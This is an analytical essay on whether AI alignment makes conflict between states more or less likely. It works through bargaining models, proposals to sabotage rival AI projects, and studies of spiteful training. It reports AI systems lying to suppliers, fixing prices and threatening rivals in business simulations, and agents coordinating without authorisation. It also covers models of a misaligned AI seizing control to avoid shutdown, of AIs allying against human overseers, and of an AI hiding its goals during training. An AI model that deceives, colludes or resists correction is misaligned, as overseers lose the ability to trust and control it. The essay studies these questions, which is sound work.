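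Even this would leave out the principal, because in most of the nuclear games the model either plays a country's leader or advises leaders whose wishes take up a sentence or two. It has nobody whose real preferences it could serve or betray. A better test of loyal AIs would give each one a principal who has decided in advance how much they value each outcome. The AI could consult its principal, but doing so would take time. The game would also need settlements that both principals prefer to war. Experimenters could then count how often the AIs missed such a settlement, and ask the principals afterwards whether they would have approved of the fight.

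## Does a rival's well-controlled AI give a state more reason to attack?

In those experiments, the AI agents were already in charge of something, but North and South could also go to war before either country's AI has done any fighting. If North is about to finish an AI that would make it much stronger, South may prefer to fight while it still can. Strategists call this a preventive attack. An AI that North can rely on would add more to its power than an unreliable one, so progress in alignment could give South more reason to attack.

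### Fighting before the balance shifts

Suppose the disputed strip brings in 100 this decade and 100 in the next, and war costs each side 20. South has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance once North's AI is running. Whoever wins a war today keeps the income for both decades, so attacking today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to South.

North can hand over at most 100 now, which is all of this decade's income. It would like to promise a share of the next decade's income too, but South has no reason to believe that promise. By then, South could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 from fighting, so North could keep everything without provoking a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to South, so South attacks.

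The war leaves North with 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40. If North could guarantee South 30 in the second decade, South could get 130 and North 70, and both would be better off than after a war. As Powell showed, a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even when neither side is wrong about the other's strength.

A smaller shift would not, because if South still expected a better than 40% chance of winning in the second decade, North would have to leave it more than 20 to avoid a war, and peace could be worth more than 120. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same reasoning to a war between AIs and people. Goldstein warns that AIs able to improve themselves could gain power in sudden jumps, and suggests capping increases in their capabilities.

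### What North's control over its AI changes

Now suppose South isn't sure that North will be able to control its AI. If North can, South gets nothing in the second decade, as before. If North can't, the AI might be so erratic that North's generals switch it off. The balance of power would then stay where it is, and South could expect at least 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50. Or the AI might seize the strip from both countries, and might also do damage worth 100 to each of them.

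The table shows how much South would gain by attacking now, compared with the best peace North could offer. A negative number means South prefers peace. The table assumes that a war would end the AI project, whoever won.

| What North's AI would do if North couldn't control it | 10% chance of control | 50% chance of control | 90% chance of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | −25 | −5 | 15 |
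| Seize the strip | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Seize the strip and do damage worth 100 to each country | 110 | 70 | 30 |

If an uncontrolled AI would be useless, better alignment can lead South to attack when it otherwise wouldn't, because South has a reason to attack only if it thinks its rival has more than a 60% chance of controlling the AI. If an uncontrolled AI would seize the strip, alignment makes no difference to South, which loses the strip either way. If an uncontrolled AI would seize the strip and also do great damage, better alignment gives South less reason to attack.

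Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI built by an American company. Such doubts would give them less reason to attack. But Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance. Mueller's argument fits an AI that people could still switch off, while Delaney's fits one that could overpower a state.

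North's decision to build the AI also depends on control. Suppose an uncontrolled AI would do damage worth 100 to each country. In the second decade, North would get 100 if it controlled the AI, lose 100 if it didn't, and get 50 if it never built the AI. So it should build only if it thinks the chance of control is above 75%. At 50%, a well-informed North would not build the AI, and South would have no reason to attack. At 90%, North would build it, and South would gain 30 by attacking. Alignment can therefore make war more likely even when an uncontrolled AI would be the worst outcome for everyone, because it makes the AI worth building. But if North overrated its control and built the AI anyway, better control would reduce South's motive to attack.

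Some researchers see the shared danger as a possible basis for agreement. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared risks, including misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Katzke (2025) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. Solving alignment would remove one reason for holding back. But Katzke also counts great-power war among the dangers of a race, and that danger would remain.

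### When many owners have reliable AIs

Seth Herd's LessWrong post *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* considers what happens after the first AI is built. Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders from the people who run the projects. Those people could try to stop everyone else from building AGI, but Herd thinks early systems would have to do this by sabotaging software and then monitoring the whole world. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and they might not dare to try.

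AGIs that can improve themselves would then spread to more and more owners. Eventually, one owner might order an AGI to hide, build up its strength and take over. Herd thinks whoever strikes first would probably win, so every owner has a reason to strike before the others. If each owner independently had a 1% chance per year of giving such an order, the chance that at least one had done so would reach 63% after 20 years with five owners, or after two years with 50.

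A commenter objected that two of Herd's steps conflict, because if the first attack wins, the first owner of an AGI could have stopped everybody else. Another replied that an attack can succeed and still be very bloody, so cautious owners might put it off until somebody worse acted. Others doubted that attacking first would give such an advantage, or expected each AGI to warn its owner that a fight would end in disaster. A warning should help if the owner would also suffer, but a loyal AGI might instead report that striking first would work.

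After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive a handful of AGIs run by a few governments, though not indefinitely. Most of the argument shows only that alignment doesn't remove the risk. But loyalty matters to the last step, since few people would order an AGI to take over if they expected it to keep the gains for itself. Herd was unsure whether to keep helping with alignment before working out the likely consequences.

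*AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay that also assumes states control their AGIs, concludes that aligned AGI wouldn't greatly increase the probability of conflict. It considers a dominant state and a challenger. If the dominant state suddenly pulls further ahead, the challenger is too weak to stop it. In the example above, if South had only a 30% chance of winning now, it would expect 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 from attacking, and North could easily offer it more. If the challenger pulls ahead instead, the dominant state could attack, but it would risk nuclear retaliation. The essay notes that some prominent people wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, but American leaders refused. If progress is slow, neither side gains much by attacking over a narrow lead.

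The essay is less reassuring about smaller attacks. An AGI could break into a rival's computers without anyone noticing, which would make a non-aggression pact hard to enforce. Rivals might wear each other down through many acts of sabotage too small to detect. One commenter objected that an AGI may stay aligned only while its owners limit its power, and that an arms race would push them to exceed that limit. The author conceded having drawn too sharp a line between aligned and unaligned AGI. If the commenter is right, North's chance of control could fall from 90% at the start of the race to much less by the end.

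### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

If South is sure to attack in response, North does better not to build the AI. North would have to leave South 120 over the two decades, as much as South would get by attacking, but it could keep 80, twice what it would get from war. South's willingness to attack could therefore prevent a war, provided North knew about it in time.

In 2025, safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy of this kind. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect states to launch cyberattacks on a rival's data centres, or bomb them if necessary, to stop it from racing to superintelligence. They think this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

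Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each. Delaney sees a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the strategy works as its supporters expect. The same estimates imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States doesn't back down, the outcome most likely to lead to a large war.

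A preventive attack can be smaller than a war. The options Delaney lists begin with cyberattacks and cutting cables. Suppose sabotage lowers South's payoff by 5 and has a 40% chance of preserving the balance of power. If North is certain to control its AI, South can expect to gain 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 15. But if South thinks North has only a 20% chance of controlling the AI, and that the AI would otherwise be useless, South can expect to lose 1, since 0.2 × 0.4 × 50 − 5 = −1. So North's control of its AI can make minor attacks worthwhile for South, as well as wars.

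The strategy also needs a line that North knows it mustn't cross. AI improves gradually, and Delaney notes that a country could keep adding computers without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. South could respond with small attacks and escalate them as the project grew, which would at least show North where the line was. Secrecy is a harder problem, because North could get 130 over the two decades instead of 80 if it could finish a reliable AI without South noticing. Deterrence by sabotage would therefore need much the same inspections as a treaty.

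Other critics object to basing peace on threats to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. RAND has published a strategy called AGI Rideout, which would make a country's AI industry hard to disable and prepare its armed forces to counter a rival's new weapons. These plans conflict with MAIM, which works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should build data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, while someone who wants the United States to race ahead should harden them.

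### Would a state really attack?

Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies the example, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let one state disarm another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs almost simultaneously, without having tested the whole plan. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea is far poorer than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

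If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed South wouldn't lose everything in the second decade, and keeping any share above 20 could make peace worth more to it than attacking now. North's nuclear weapons would also make attacking more harmful to South. If South's losses from war exceeded 40, it would prefer a peace worth 100 even without a promise about the next decade. These are good reasons to think a country like China wouldn't start a major war over American AI. States without nuclear weapons would have less protection, and sabotage would still be possible.

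Leaders might attack anyway if they believed that a rival's AI would make their nuclear weapons useless. Mueller argues that such beliefs matter more to stability than what the technology can actually do. Clark (2025) writes in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them prepare, but could also make war more likely. News about alignment could have a similar effect. If South had been calm because it thought North's AI was unreliable, a convincing demonstration of North's control would alarm it.

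*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) analyzes three scenarios and suggests that the probability of preventive war is low. War appears more likely if a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than if it wants to prevent a rival from getting one. The arithmetic is the same with the roles reversed. Suppose North has finished its AI and would win 80% of the time now, but only 50% once South had built one too. Attacking now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 to North, and peace is worth at most 100 + 30 = 130. North's control over its AI matters a great deal, because North could hardly plan such a war around an AI it didn't trust.

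*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends talks with China about AGI. CNAS stresses that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth or military power, which might take time or fail. If it took a long time, the country's rivals would have less reason to attack at once.

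### Sharing the method or guaranteeing restraint

North could try to calm South by sharing its alignment methods. This would help most if South had a similar AI that it couldn't control. If the methods raised South's chance of winning in the second decade from 20% to 50%, peace could be worth 130 to South, and it would no longer want to attack. If South had no comparable AI, the methods would do little for it, though it might worry less about North losing control of its AI. North would then also have to share access to the AI itself, or some of the wealth it produced.

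A reliable AI might also let North make promises it couldn't make otherwise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it wouldn't use AI to threaten their survival. Making a large sacrifice up front wouldn't prove much, because an aggressive government would also make it, wait until it was dominant and then attack. A peaceful government might also change its mind or lose power. But if North built an AI that refused to help threaten another state's survival, even when its operators asked, the promise wouldn't depend on who governed North.

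An imperfect guarantee could be enough. Suppose South would get 50 in the second decade if the guarantee held and nothing if it failed. South would then only need to believe that the guarantee had a better than 40% chance of holding. Patell and Guest similarly argue that partial reassurance may be enough, since rivals don't know whether AI can bring such dominance or whether the United States would abuse it.

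North would find it hard to give South even partial reassurance. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train the refusals away. South would have to check both that North's known AIs would refuse and that North had no secret ones. An AI that refused to plan an invasion might still invent something that North's army could use in one, or help build a successor that wouldn't refuse.

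Patell and Guest also consider having the United States keep many of its AI chips in another country. The United States could use them remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. If North had promised South 25 in the second decade, chips worth 30 would be enough to make North keep its word. But AI might make North so rich that it no longer cared about losing them, so the value of the chips held abroad might have to grow with North's economy. South would also need this arrangement in place before North finished its AI, because afterwards South would be too weak to insist on it.

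## Would misaligned AIs fight more than aligned ones, or less?

Alignment doesn't necessarily make war more likely, even though loyal AIs could go to war in many ways. If North's and South's AIs weren't loyal, they would have their own aims and might fight over those instead.

Let a be the chance that alignment succeeds. Let C<sub>1</sub> be the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AIs if it succeeds, and C<sub>2</sub> the chance if it fails. The overall risk of such a conflict is then

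R = a × C<sub>1</sub> + (1 − a) × C<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose better research raises a from 0.5 to 0.8. With invented values for the two chances of conflict, the risk could fall, stay the same or rise:

| C<sub>1</sub> (alignment succeeds) | C<sub>2</sub> (alignment fails) | R when a = 0.5 | R when a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 5% | 10% | 13% |

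The change in R is always 0.3 × (C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub>), so its direction depends only on which chance is larger. Even a perfect account of how loyal AIs end up at war would give us only C<sub>1</sub>.

The formula leaves out mixed cases, in which only one side's AI is loyal, and it assumes that raising a doesn't change C<sub>1</sub> or C<sub>2</sub>.

R also doesn't measure every benefit of alignment. Suppose the misaligned AIs in the last row also had a 40% chance of taking control from people, and the aligned AIs had none. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.8 would then add 3 percentage points to the risk of war but cut the risk of a takeover from 20% to 8%. So even someone who was sure that loyal AIs would fight more could have a good reason to want them.

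The two kinds of war might not be equally bad either. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that conflict can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one of the AIs is sufficiently aligned. If all of them ignored what people want, people would get little from the future whether the AIs fought or not. This is plausible for wars that begin after AIs have taken over. But a war between misaligned AIs that began while people still ran the world could kill as many people as any other war.

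### Why misaligned AIs might fight more

Macé and colleagues suggest that training can make AIs spiteful by rewarding them for doing better than each other. They call an AI spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate what others want as an end in itself.

Suppose a developer trains two AIs in a simulated market and keeps whichever earns more. Their earnings are r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>. The first AI can either find a new customer, which adds 2 to r<sub>1</sub>, or wreck the other's delivery, which takes 3 off r<sub>2</sub>. If the developer rewarded each AI for its own earnings, it would do better to find the customer. But what counts here is the lead, r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>, and sabotage adds more to that. After many rounds of this, the first AI may act as if it were maximising

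r<sub>1</sub> − αr<sub>2</sub>,

where α measures how much it wants the other to lose. At α = 0 it doesn't care about the other's earnings, and at α = 1 it values a point lost by the other as much as a point it gains. In this market, it prefers sabotage once α is above 2/3.

Such an AI would be dangerous because it has no reason to prefer mutual peace to mutual war. In the earlier game, North and South get 50 each if neither attacks and 30 each if both do, but an AI with α = 1 values both results at 0. Spite also makes it harder to reach a settlement. The earlier example of spiteful bargainers used α = 0.5. More generally, the range of settlements that both sides in that example prefer to war is 40(1 − α)/(1 + α) points wide, so it shrinks as α rises and disappears at α = 1.

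The AI doesn't have to learn this exact objective. It might come to care about something that correlated with high earnings in training, such as having many customers, and want its rivals to have few. A developer might predict that the AI would be competitive even if they couldn't predict which of these goals it would learn. Similarly, an observer of human evolution could hardly have guessed everything people would care about, but might have guessed from the competition for food and mates that people would sometimes want to hurt each other.

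Macé and colleagues describe other ways that spite could arise:

- In games like Chicken, an AI gets its way more often if others believe it is willing to crash. Training may therefore favour AIs that really do want to hurt those who resist.
- An AI that imitates people may learn from someone who retaliates even when it brings no benefit. People who negotiate also tend to overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss.
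- AIs may keep the peace in training by threatening endless punishment. If nobody ever triggers the punishment, training does nothing to correct its harshness, and a real provocation after deployment could set it off.

Successful alignment would remove spite and other conflict-prone preferences, unless the principal shared them. Macé and colleagues mention a taste for risk and an excessive concern for honour or status. Status is especially hard to bargain over, because two AIs that each want to be the most powerful in the world cannot both succeed.

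A misaligned AI also has no principal to restrain it. North's ministers have some chance of stopping a loyal AI from starting a war they don't want, because it cares what they say when it consults them. A misaligned AI might consult them only to appear loyal.

It might also ignore much of the harm that makes peace attractive to people. Suppose two evenly matched sides could fight over a prize worth 100, and each would lose machinery worth 15 and human lives valued at 25. If their AIs count all of these losses, both prefer any division between 10/90 and 90/10 to war. If the AIs count only the machinery, the range shrinks to divisions between 35/65 and 65/35. The AIs would then have less reason to avoid a war that is just as destructive.

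### Why they might get along

Misalignment could also remove the dispute between the AIs. Suppose North and South build their systems from the same model. If alignment succeeds, each copy takes its own government's side over the strip. If alignment fails the same way in both, the copies may both want a world full of paperclips and not care which of them makes the paperclips. They would then have no reason to fight each other, though they would be dangerous to people.

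This depends on exactly what the copies want. They agree if each wants paperclips to exist, but they are rivals if each wants its own survival or reward, however similar they are. Copies of a model can also fight when they have different tasks, as Anthropic found when it gave three Claude agents conflicting orders about one program.

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that AIs may often go wrong together. One agent's bad behaviour can spread to others that see it, or something in their shared surroundings, such as a file they all read, can trigger it in all of them. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated in ways nobody had authorised. These agents all belonged to one company, so the case is better evidence about similar AIs than about the AIs of rival states.

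Misaligned AIs from different developers could still have a common interest in escaping human control. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r at every step until people shut it down. They do so with probability p at each step. The AI values a reward one step later at only γ times as much. If it stays under human control, its expected reward is

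r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

If it instead seizes control at a one-time cost C, it misses one step's reward but can never be shut down, so it gets

γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, staying under control is worth about 50r to the AI and seizing control is worth 99r − C, so the AI gains from a takeover if C is below about 49r. Saklakov assumes that a single AI acts alone and always succeeds. If two misaligned AIs could succeed only together, each could gain up to about 49r from an alliance and would risk losing that gain by attacking the other first.

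An alliance like this might not last. Once people could no longer shut either AI down, the two would have no common enemy and the whole world to divide. One might betray the other earlier by reporting the plot to its developers in return for more freedom. Saklakov mentions that misaligned AIs might cooperate against people or compete with each other, and leaves the question open.

Misaligned AIs might also lack the national quarrels that loyal ones inherit. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't care about the border's history or who prays at a holy site. It wants metal and energy, which are easy to divide, but it may want all it can get, while North's government might be content with the strip. Disputes between misaligned AIs could therefore be simpler than those between governments but involve far more resources.

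In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the AIs of rival states strike a deal. The scenario helps readers imagine how rival AIs could make peace at the expense of the people who built them, but it isn't evidence that real AIs would do so, because its authors chose the outcome.

Many of these arguments depend on how similar the AIs are. Copies of one model that were misaligned in the same way might well fight less than loyal AIs, while AIs that rival developers trained to beat competitors might fight more. So it matters a great deal whether governments buy their systems from the same few companies or build their own.

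### Cartels and price wars

The most relevant experiments simulate vending machine businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model runs one for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. They can undercut each other, agree on prices, or threaten a model that breaks an agreement.

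Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also behaved badly, for example by lying about paying refunds and using their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Anthropic traced some of this to training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says the company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in standing up to hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8.

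Anderson overstates the change in writing that the lies, cartels and threats then disappeared. Andon Labs found no more lies about refunds or attempts to control competitors through their supplies. But Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and it frequently threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price. When it refused to do something unethical, the reason seemed to be fear of the consequences rather than a moral objection.

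Opus 4.8 was also worse at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. The missing training may not explain all of this. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs had it reason less, perhaps because it then filled up its memory less often.

Cartels became more common again with the next model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. A gap at least this large would come up about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. In five runs of the Arena, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

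The agents didn't always keep their agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price agreements and then broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and a Kimi model one. By September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had found that none of these three models colluded, though all deceived suppliers.

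So badly behaved models fought less in some ways and more in others. Opus 5 took part in a cartel, which is a kind of peace between competitors at their customers' expense, but it also broke a truce, which restarts the fight. It is unclear how much of this behaviour was disloyal, since an owner who cared only about money might have welcomed a cartel. The models also often knew that they were in a simulation, so they may have treated the other agents as pieces in a game.

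The comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 suggests that developers can change how an AI treats its rivals by changing its training. But it doesn't test the theory that relative rewards produce spite, because Anthropic describes the training it removed only as being about business skills and hostile agents, and the two models differ in other ways too.

### Reducing conflict when alignment fails

If training can make an AI less inclined to fight without getting its goals right, developers could reduce conflict by lowering C<sub>2</sub> instead of raising a. In the first row of the table, lowering C<sub>2</sub> from 15% to 10% would reduce R from 10% to 7.5% when a is 0.5. To get the same reduction through alignment alone, they would have to raise a to 0.75.

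Macé and colleagues focus on spite because an AI's preferences are likely to last longer than its other traits. An AI has a reason to protect its preferences from later changes. If developers prevented spite from forming, the AI might remain free of it even if its goals were otherwise wrong.

Some of the changes they suggest are simple. Developers could reward each AI for its own results instead of for beating others, or add a small reward for helping them. They could replace contests that only one side can win with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also look for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour, penalise that behaviour, and remove examples of pointless revenge from the human data the AI learns from.

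Developers who couldn't give an AI the right goals could still control its spite, because that is easier. To align an AI that manages a factory, they would have to get it to want what the owner wants. To avoid making it spiteful, they might only have to stop rewarding it for damage to other factories, whatever it ends up wanting for its own factory.

Even this could fail, depending on how AIs acquire goals. An AI may pick up rough motives early in training that later become a lasting goal. Once it understands that it is in training, it behaves well to protect that goal, and further training no longer changes what it wants. Developers would then have to remove spite early, which would require predicting which motives a task would produce and which of those would last.

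The order of training may matter little, with an AI's goals depending mainly on what its training rewards overall and what neural networks learn most easily. Developers could then reduce spite by training AIs on fewer competitive tasks. But if networks easily learn to hide their goals, an AI might act peacefully in training regardless of its goals. Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers can make misaligned AIs less spiteful, but they think the idea deserves more work because some of the changes might take few resources.

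Developers would also need a way to distinguish spite from useful punishment, since an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit. If South's AI cuts off trade after North breaks a treaty, it may be enforcing the treaty or acting out of spite. A test could check whether the AI still punishes when it has nothing to gain and nobody will ever find out. Anderson warns that using another AI to catch bad behaviour won't solve the problem while that behaviour still earns high rewards, because models may learn to do it more subtly.

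Competition between developers is another obstacle, because a company whose AI becomes easier to cheat may restore the old training. Anthropic was already working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model's behaviour ethical.

Making a loyal AI less spiteful could harm its principal. If South knew that North's AI no longer wanted revenge, South might offer North a worse deal. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since South might not know about the change or might already have committed to a demand. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, people would lose nothing if it got worse deals.

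Work on spite makes the most difference when alignment fails, because successful alignment would remove unwanted spite anyway. But Macé and colleagues also think that conflict harms people most when at least one AI is aligned. For anyone who cares mainly about how valuable the future is to people, this work is therefore most useful when one side's AI is loyal and the other's is not. A misaligned AI without spite would be more likely to accept a settlement with the loyal one, which would leave the people the loyal AI served with something worth having.

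If every AI were misaligned, making them less spiteful could backfire. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its agents are willing to defer to one another partly because they were trained to work under another agent's direction. Training AIs to get along might likewise help them unite against people. Suppose developers lowered C<sub>2</sub> from 15% to 10%, but the AIs' improved cooperation raised the chance of a takeover from 40% to 50%. The risk of war would fall by 5 percentage points, but the risk of takeover would rise by 10. Rewarding each AI only for its own results seems less likely to raise the risk of takeover than rewarding AIs for helping each other, because it removes a reason to attack rivals without adding a reason to side with them.

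## Should an AI be loyal only to its principal?

If North's ministers order their AI to black out South's cities, and mean it, a perfectly loyal AI obeys. A developer could build an AI whose loyalty has limits. Such an AI might give some weight to South's interests, or obey the law even when the ministers tell it not to. The developer might also ban certain uses for every customer. Or the two governments could take their dispute to an AI that serves neither.

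### How the alternatives would work

In the earlier game between North and South, each side gets 50 if neither attacks and 30 if both do. A lone attacker gets 55 and leaves the other side with 5. A loyal AI attacks whatever it expects the other side to do. Suppose North's AI instead counts each point for South as a fifth of a point for North. It then values the results like this:

| | South holds fire | South attacks |
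|---|---|---|
| **North holds fire** | 60 | 16 |
| **North attacks** | 56 | 36 |

This AI holds fire if it expects South to do the same, but still fights back if it expects an attack. Any weight above a ninth produces this result. If both AIs care this much about the other side, neither gains by breaking the peace, though each would still attack if it expected the other to.

However, a caring AI is easier to exploit. When North and South divide a prize of 100 and war is worth 30 to each, a loyal AI refuses any share below 30. The caring AI accepts 20, because it values that split at 20 + 80/5 = 36, the same as war (30 + 30/5). If South finds this out, it can offer North 20, and North's ministers get 10 less than a loyal AI would have won for them. They could avoid this by having their AI care only about rivals whose AIs care in return, much as the flexible lawyers in the divorce example cooperate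 only with each other.

An AI that obeys the law would refuse to bomb a hospital, whoever gave the order. Obeying the law would help less in the dispute over the strip. International law forbids most attacks on other states but allows self-defence, and since both countries claim the strip, each AI might conclude that its side was defending its territory. National law is an even weaker limit, because North's government can often change it.

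A developer's limits on its AI work best when both sides buy from that developer. If the company lets nobody use its AI to plan a surprise attack, North and South give up the same option. But if South builds its own AI, the limit restrains only North.

A mediator would need reliable information as well as neutrality. In the earlier example with hidden costs, war is worth 45 to a tough B and 15 to a weak one. A considers the two equally likely, so it demands 85 and gets 57.5 on average. If a mediator has to rely on what B tells it, a weak B will claim to be tough. A mediator that always keeps the peace therefore has to give both types the same share, which must be at least 45 for a tough B to accept. That leaves A with at most 55, so A does better without the mediator.

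If the mediator can inspect B's army, it can give a tough B 46 and a weak B 30. A then averages 62, and nobody does worse than they would without the mediator. But B would have to show the mediator secrets that it hides from A, and both sides would have to trust whoever built the mediator.

### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that AIs can each be aligned and still form a group that does harm. The attack game proves this, because two loyal AIs both attack and leave their governments worse off than peace would.

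But the example doesn't show that loyal AIs usually produce bad results. If a lone attacker got 45 instead of 55, the same two AIs could keep the peace, since neither would gain by attacking first. Whether the AIs are aligned as a group depends on their situation as well as on each AI.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a more ordinary failure, in which competing AI booking services in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though the fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

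Suppose that 90 couples want to eat out and there are 100 free tables. If each couple's AI books one table, everyone eats. If each AI books two so that its couple can choose later, the first 50 couples take all the tables. The other 40 couples stay at home, and 50 booked tables go unused.

Trivedi and colleagues also cite real cases, such as pricing algorithms that learned to charge high prices without communicating. These algorithms pursued narrow targets, so they are weak evidence about AIs that understand what their principals want. A loyal booking AI might release the spare table once its couple had chosen. But it would still have a reason to book two tables if it expected other AIs to do the same.

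Sharing a goal doesn't guarantee success either. Two rescue AIs that can't communicate may each send its only boat to the same island. AIs that cooperate can also harm outsiders, for example if North's and South's AIs settle their dispute by dividing a third country's land. Großmann makes the general point that even an aligned group may cause harm once it deals with other people and institutions.

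Trivedi and colleagues mainly criticise developers for training and testing AIs against a world that doesn't react to them. Suppose North's AI learns from past crises that South backs down 80% of the time when North mobilises its army. North gains 20 when South backs down and loses 40 when it doesn't, so mobilising seems to gain North an average of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8. If the AI then mobilises in every crisis, South will learn to stand firm. Once South backs down only half the time, North loses an average of 10 each time it mobilises.

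Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of behaviour self-undermining and want developers to test AIs against opponents that adapt. That is good advice, but not a reason to make AIs less loyal. The failed mobilisations harm North's ministers, so they want an AI that can foresee South's reaction.

The 2022 essay that recommended democratic procedures over intent alignment also argues that researchers should align AI with society before they solve intent alignment. Otherwise, a government or company with a loyal AI would have a reason to block a later shift to AIs that serve society as a whole, because it would lose power.

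The worry about timing is plausible, but democracy within each country wouldn't settle a dispute between them. North's voters might want the strip even more than its ministers do. If the two countries voted together, and North had 30 million people to South's 10 million, South would have little reason to accept the result.

Someone would have to decide how much each side's interests count. Großmann points out that people's values conflict and change over time, and that AI may itself change them. Gabriel and Keeling have suggested aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process instead of with one set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair. North and South might agree on that more easily than on a border, since neither knows in advance exactly what a process will produce, but if they can guess the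 result, they will argue about the process instead.

### When an AI refuses an order

An AI that can refuse its principal's orders will sometimes be wrong to do so. Suppose North's ministers give 1,000 orders, and the AI ought to refuse 10 of them. It recognises 9 of the 10, but also refuses 5% of the other 990, which is about 50, so roughly 85% of its refusals are mistakes. The ministers could correct these mistakes if they were able to overrule the AI, but they could then overrule the 9 correct refusals too, and without that power some of the 50 mistaken refusals may lead to deaths.

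The danger of such mistakes depends on what the AI does next. If it only declines to help, the ministers can give the job to someone else and have the AI retrained later. If it disables North's drones or warns South, the ministers have lost control of it and may find it as hard to stop as a misaligned AI.

Developers could build an AI that can refuse orders but never resists retraining. This would keep people in charge. But any method that lets North correct its AI's mistakes also lets North remove the limits that South was relying on.

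### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over a developer's limits on the use of its AI ended up in court. US defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

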